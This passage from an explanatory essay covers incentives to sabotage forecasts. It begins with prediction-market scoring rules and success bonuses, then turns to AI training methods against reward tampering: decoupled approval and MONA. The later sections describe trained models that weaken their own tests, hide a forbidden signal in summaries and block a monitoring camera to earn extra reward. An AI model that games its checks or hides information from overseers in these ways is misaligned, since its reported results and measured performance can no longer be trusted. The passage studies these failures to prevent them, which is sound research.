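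Macey and Enriques would let lawfully informed traders trade, because trading on better information "usually improves the only product the market creates", which is the price. They would leave breaches of confidence to existing law and refuse contracts on outcomes that traders could influence. This division works if knowledge and control belong to different people. The soldier charged over the Maduro operation allegedly had both, so a rule that separates informed traders from influential ones could not treat him as merely informed.

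Bans on trading are also easy to get around. Players in the pitch case didn't need betting accounts, because other people placed the bets and, according to prosecutors, paid them. A ban forces the person who controls the outcome to find a partner, share the money and trust them to keep quiet. That raises both k and d, but the person can still profit by changing the outcome. A ban is also impractical for a thermometer beside a public road, because anyone could reach it and there is no list of people to ban.

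A firm could let its engineers bet on success but not on failure, so that none of them could profit in the market from a delay. But engineers who expect a delay would then have no way to trade on it. The market would lose bad news in particular, which may be what the manager wanted from it.

### A bonus for the good outcome

A scoring rule can remove the reward for sabotage without discouraging pessimistic forecasts, as Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) showed in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*. They call a rule principal-aligned if a forecaster can never gain by making things worse for the principal.

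The ordinary quadratic score isn't principal-aligned. An engineer who puts the chance of an on-time release at 10% gets 99 cents if the release is late and 19 cents if it is on time, so she earns 80 cents less if her colleagues finish on time.

Now add a bonus of 1 dollar whenever the release is on time, whatever she predicted. She still gets 99 cents for a late release, but she gets 1.19 dollars for an on-time one. For any report r, an on-time release pays her this much more than a late one:

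[1 − (1 − r)² + 1] − [1 − r²] = 2r

The bonus keeps the difference from ever being negative. Without it, the difference is 2r − 1, which is negative for every report below 50%. With a bonus of only 90 cents, anyone who reported less than 5% would still gain from a delay.

The rule remains proper because her report doesn't affect whether she receives the bonus. If the true chance is p and she reports it honestly, she expects

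1 − p(1 − p) + p = 1 + p²

which rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. Lowering the chance of success always costs her money.

Her reward for research stays the same. If she starts at 50%, and a study would take her to 90% or 10% with equal odds, her expected payment rises from 1.25 to 1.41 dollars, the same 16-cent gain as under the ordinary score. The bonus averages p dollars, and research alone doesn't change how often the release is on time, so it doesn't change the average bonus. The bonus also fixes the V-shaped rule that Li, Hartline and colleagues designed to encourage research. That rule then pays nothing for lowering the chance from 50% to 10%, but still pays 40 cents for the research.

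With the bonus, raising the chance of an on-time release from 50% to 90% is worth 56 cents instead of 16. A manager who wants the release on time should welcome this if the engineers respond by working harder. But if they can declare an unfinished program released, the bonus also pays them for a false record of success. Shi and colleagues' method therefore suits events that are hard to fake, and it needs the protections for the record described above.

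It also requires a principal who knows which outcome is good. A firm knows it wants its product on time. Strangers who bet on bitcoin have no common interest in the price rising or falling, so no bonus would suit a market like that.

### Why the bonus gets expensive

A bonus of 1 dollar for one forecaster is affordable. The difficulty is asking many people.

Ordinary scoring can pay several traders cheaply by using the automated dealer in Chakraborty and Das's game. If the first trader moves the price from 50% to 70% and the second moves it to 90%, the principal pays only once for the overall improvement from 50% to 90%. The total payment therefore stays within the same 25 cents however many people trade.

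Some of those traders will want the project to fail. Suppose an engineer finds the price at 90% and lowers it to 40%. She gains 65 cents if the release is late and loses 35 cents if it is on time, so she is $1 better off if it is late. A $1 bonus for an on-time release would remove that incentive, but a trader who moved the price from 100% to 0% would need a $2 bonus.

The firm can't give the bonus only to people who lower the price, because others would then lower the price to get it. It has to promise 2 dollars to everyone. With ten engineers, an on-time release costs 20 dollars in bonuses plus at most 25 cents in scoring payments, and with a hundred engineers the bonuses rise to 200 dollars.

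Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, any mechanism that never rewards harmful actions must, in the worst case, cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one that sometimes rewards them. They find a similar result when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

Scoring two forecasters against each other, as Hudson proposed, wouldn't solve this. Their gains and losses cancel, so the principal pays nothing extra, but whenever they disagree, one of them profits if the bad outcome happens.

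The usual case may be much less severe than the worst case. An engineer who will lose a 500-dollar contractual bonus if the release is late won't want a delay just because she could win at most a few dollars from it in a market. A firm can rely on such incentives, and it can also ask five well-informed people instead of two hundred. Public markets can't do either, because they need many traders and their operators know little about what else those traders own.

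### Grading actions the system doesn't take

An AI developer has more freedom than an exchange because she decides how each reward changes the system. One early proposal, decoupled approval, keeps the action a system carries out separate from the action its supervisor rates (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020).

At each step the system draws two possible actions independently. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The rating makes the rated action more or less likely in future. If the action it carries out corrupts the rating, the benefit goes to an unrelated action.

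For example, suppose the supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 points to whatever rating the computer is recording at that moment. In ordinary training, work gets 1 point and tampering gets 10, so the system learns to tamper. Now suppose the system trains under decoupled approval and tampers 10% of the time. One rating in ten is then 10 points too high, whichever action the supervisor was rating, so work averages 2 points and tampering averages 1. If the system tampered half the time, the averages would be 6 and 5. Work averages one point more than tampering however often the system tampers, so training keeps favouring work.

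In terms of the break-even condition, the system can still change the record, but it can't make the change benefit itself. The researchers tested this in simulated three-dimensional rooms, where ratings passed through objects the system could push around. Systems trained in the ordinary way learned to interfere with those objects, while those trained with decoupled approval learned the task they were given.

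How well the method works depends on what kind of tampering is possible. If tampering reverses ratings instead of raising them all, then when the system tampers a tenth of the time, work averages 0.9 and tampering 0.1. Once it tampers more than half the time, tampering averages more than work. A system that could rewrite the grading program to favour one action would defeat the method more directly. A simulated robot pushing objects is unlikely to do this, but a language model with access to the grader's files might.

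Decoupled approval also loses information. The supervisor rates an action that nobody carried out, so she has to judge it without seeing its results, and the system can learn only as much as she can foresee.

### Approving each step before the result is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) accepted that limit and built a method around it, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). It targets multi-step cheating, in which an early action makes a later reward easier to get.

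Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. Suppose a coding system writes tests and then a program to pass them. Its program has a 60% chance of passing strict tests and a 95% chance of passing weak ones. If a pass earns one point, writing weak tests adds 0.35 points on average, so training reinforces it.

Under MONA, the test-writing step gets no credit for the later pass. Instead, when the system writes the tests, an overseer, who may be a person or another model, rates how useful they seem for the rest of the job. If strict tests get 0.8 and weak ones 0.3, training favours strict tests. The overseer can consider effects on any later step, but the system learns only from this rating and the immediate reward.

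The researchers compared the methods on three tasks. In the coding task, a model given ordinary training learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy, so its measured score improved while its programs got worse. Under MONA it did not learn to do this. In a loan task, the model was supposed to leave a certain trait of the applicants out of its summaries. Ordinary training led it to hide a signal about the trait in the summaries so that it could use the trait in the later decision. MONA prevented that too.

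The third task took place on a small grid, where a simulated robot earned points for pushing boxes into a hole. It was supposed to push in only one, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the robot to block the camera's view with one box and then push in more. Trained with MONA, the robot pushed in only one box and earned fewer points.

Lower measured reward doesn't matter when the extra reward came from cheating, but it does matter when the system misses good plans because the overseer doesn't recognise them. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that several expert commentators first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. A system trained only on those commentators' approval would have learned to avoid the move. The overseer's judgement also matters more as tasks get longer. Researchers can work out which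 moves lead to the goal on a small grid, but someone overseeing a week-long software project may have little idea whether the third hour's work was useful.

A developer can give steps credit for rewards that come somewhat later, so that the system learns more from real results. But each time the developer extends the period that counts, some of the multi-step cheating that the method was meant to prevent comes back.

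MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. If the system writes a program that exploits existing tests, it immediately receives the full reward. Many of the cheats in *ImpossibleBench* need only one such edit. Approval does not guarantee good work either. A system rewarded for impressing its overseer can learn to write tests that look strict, and the overseer may reward those more than plain tests that would have caught the error.
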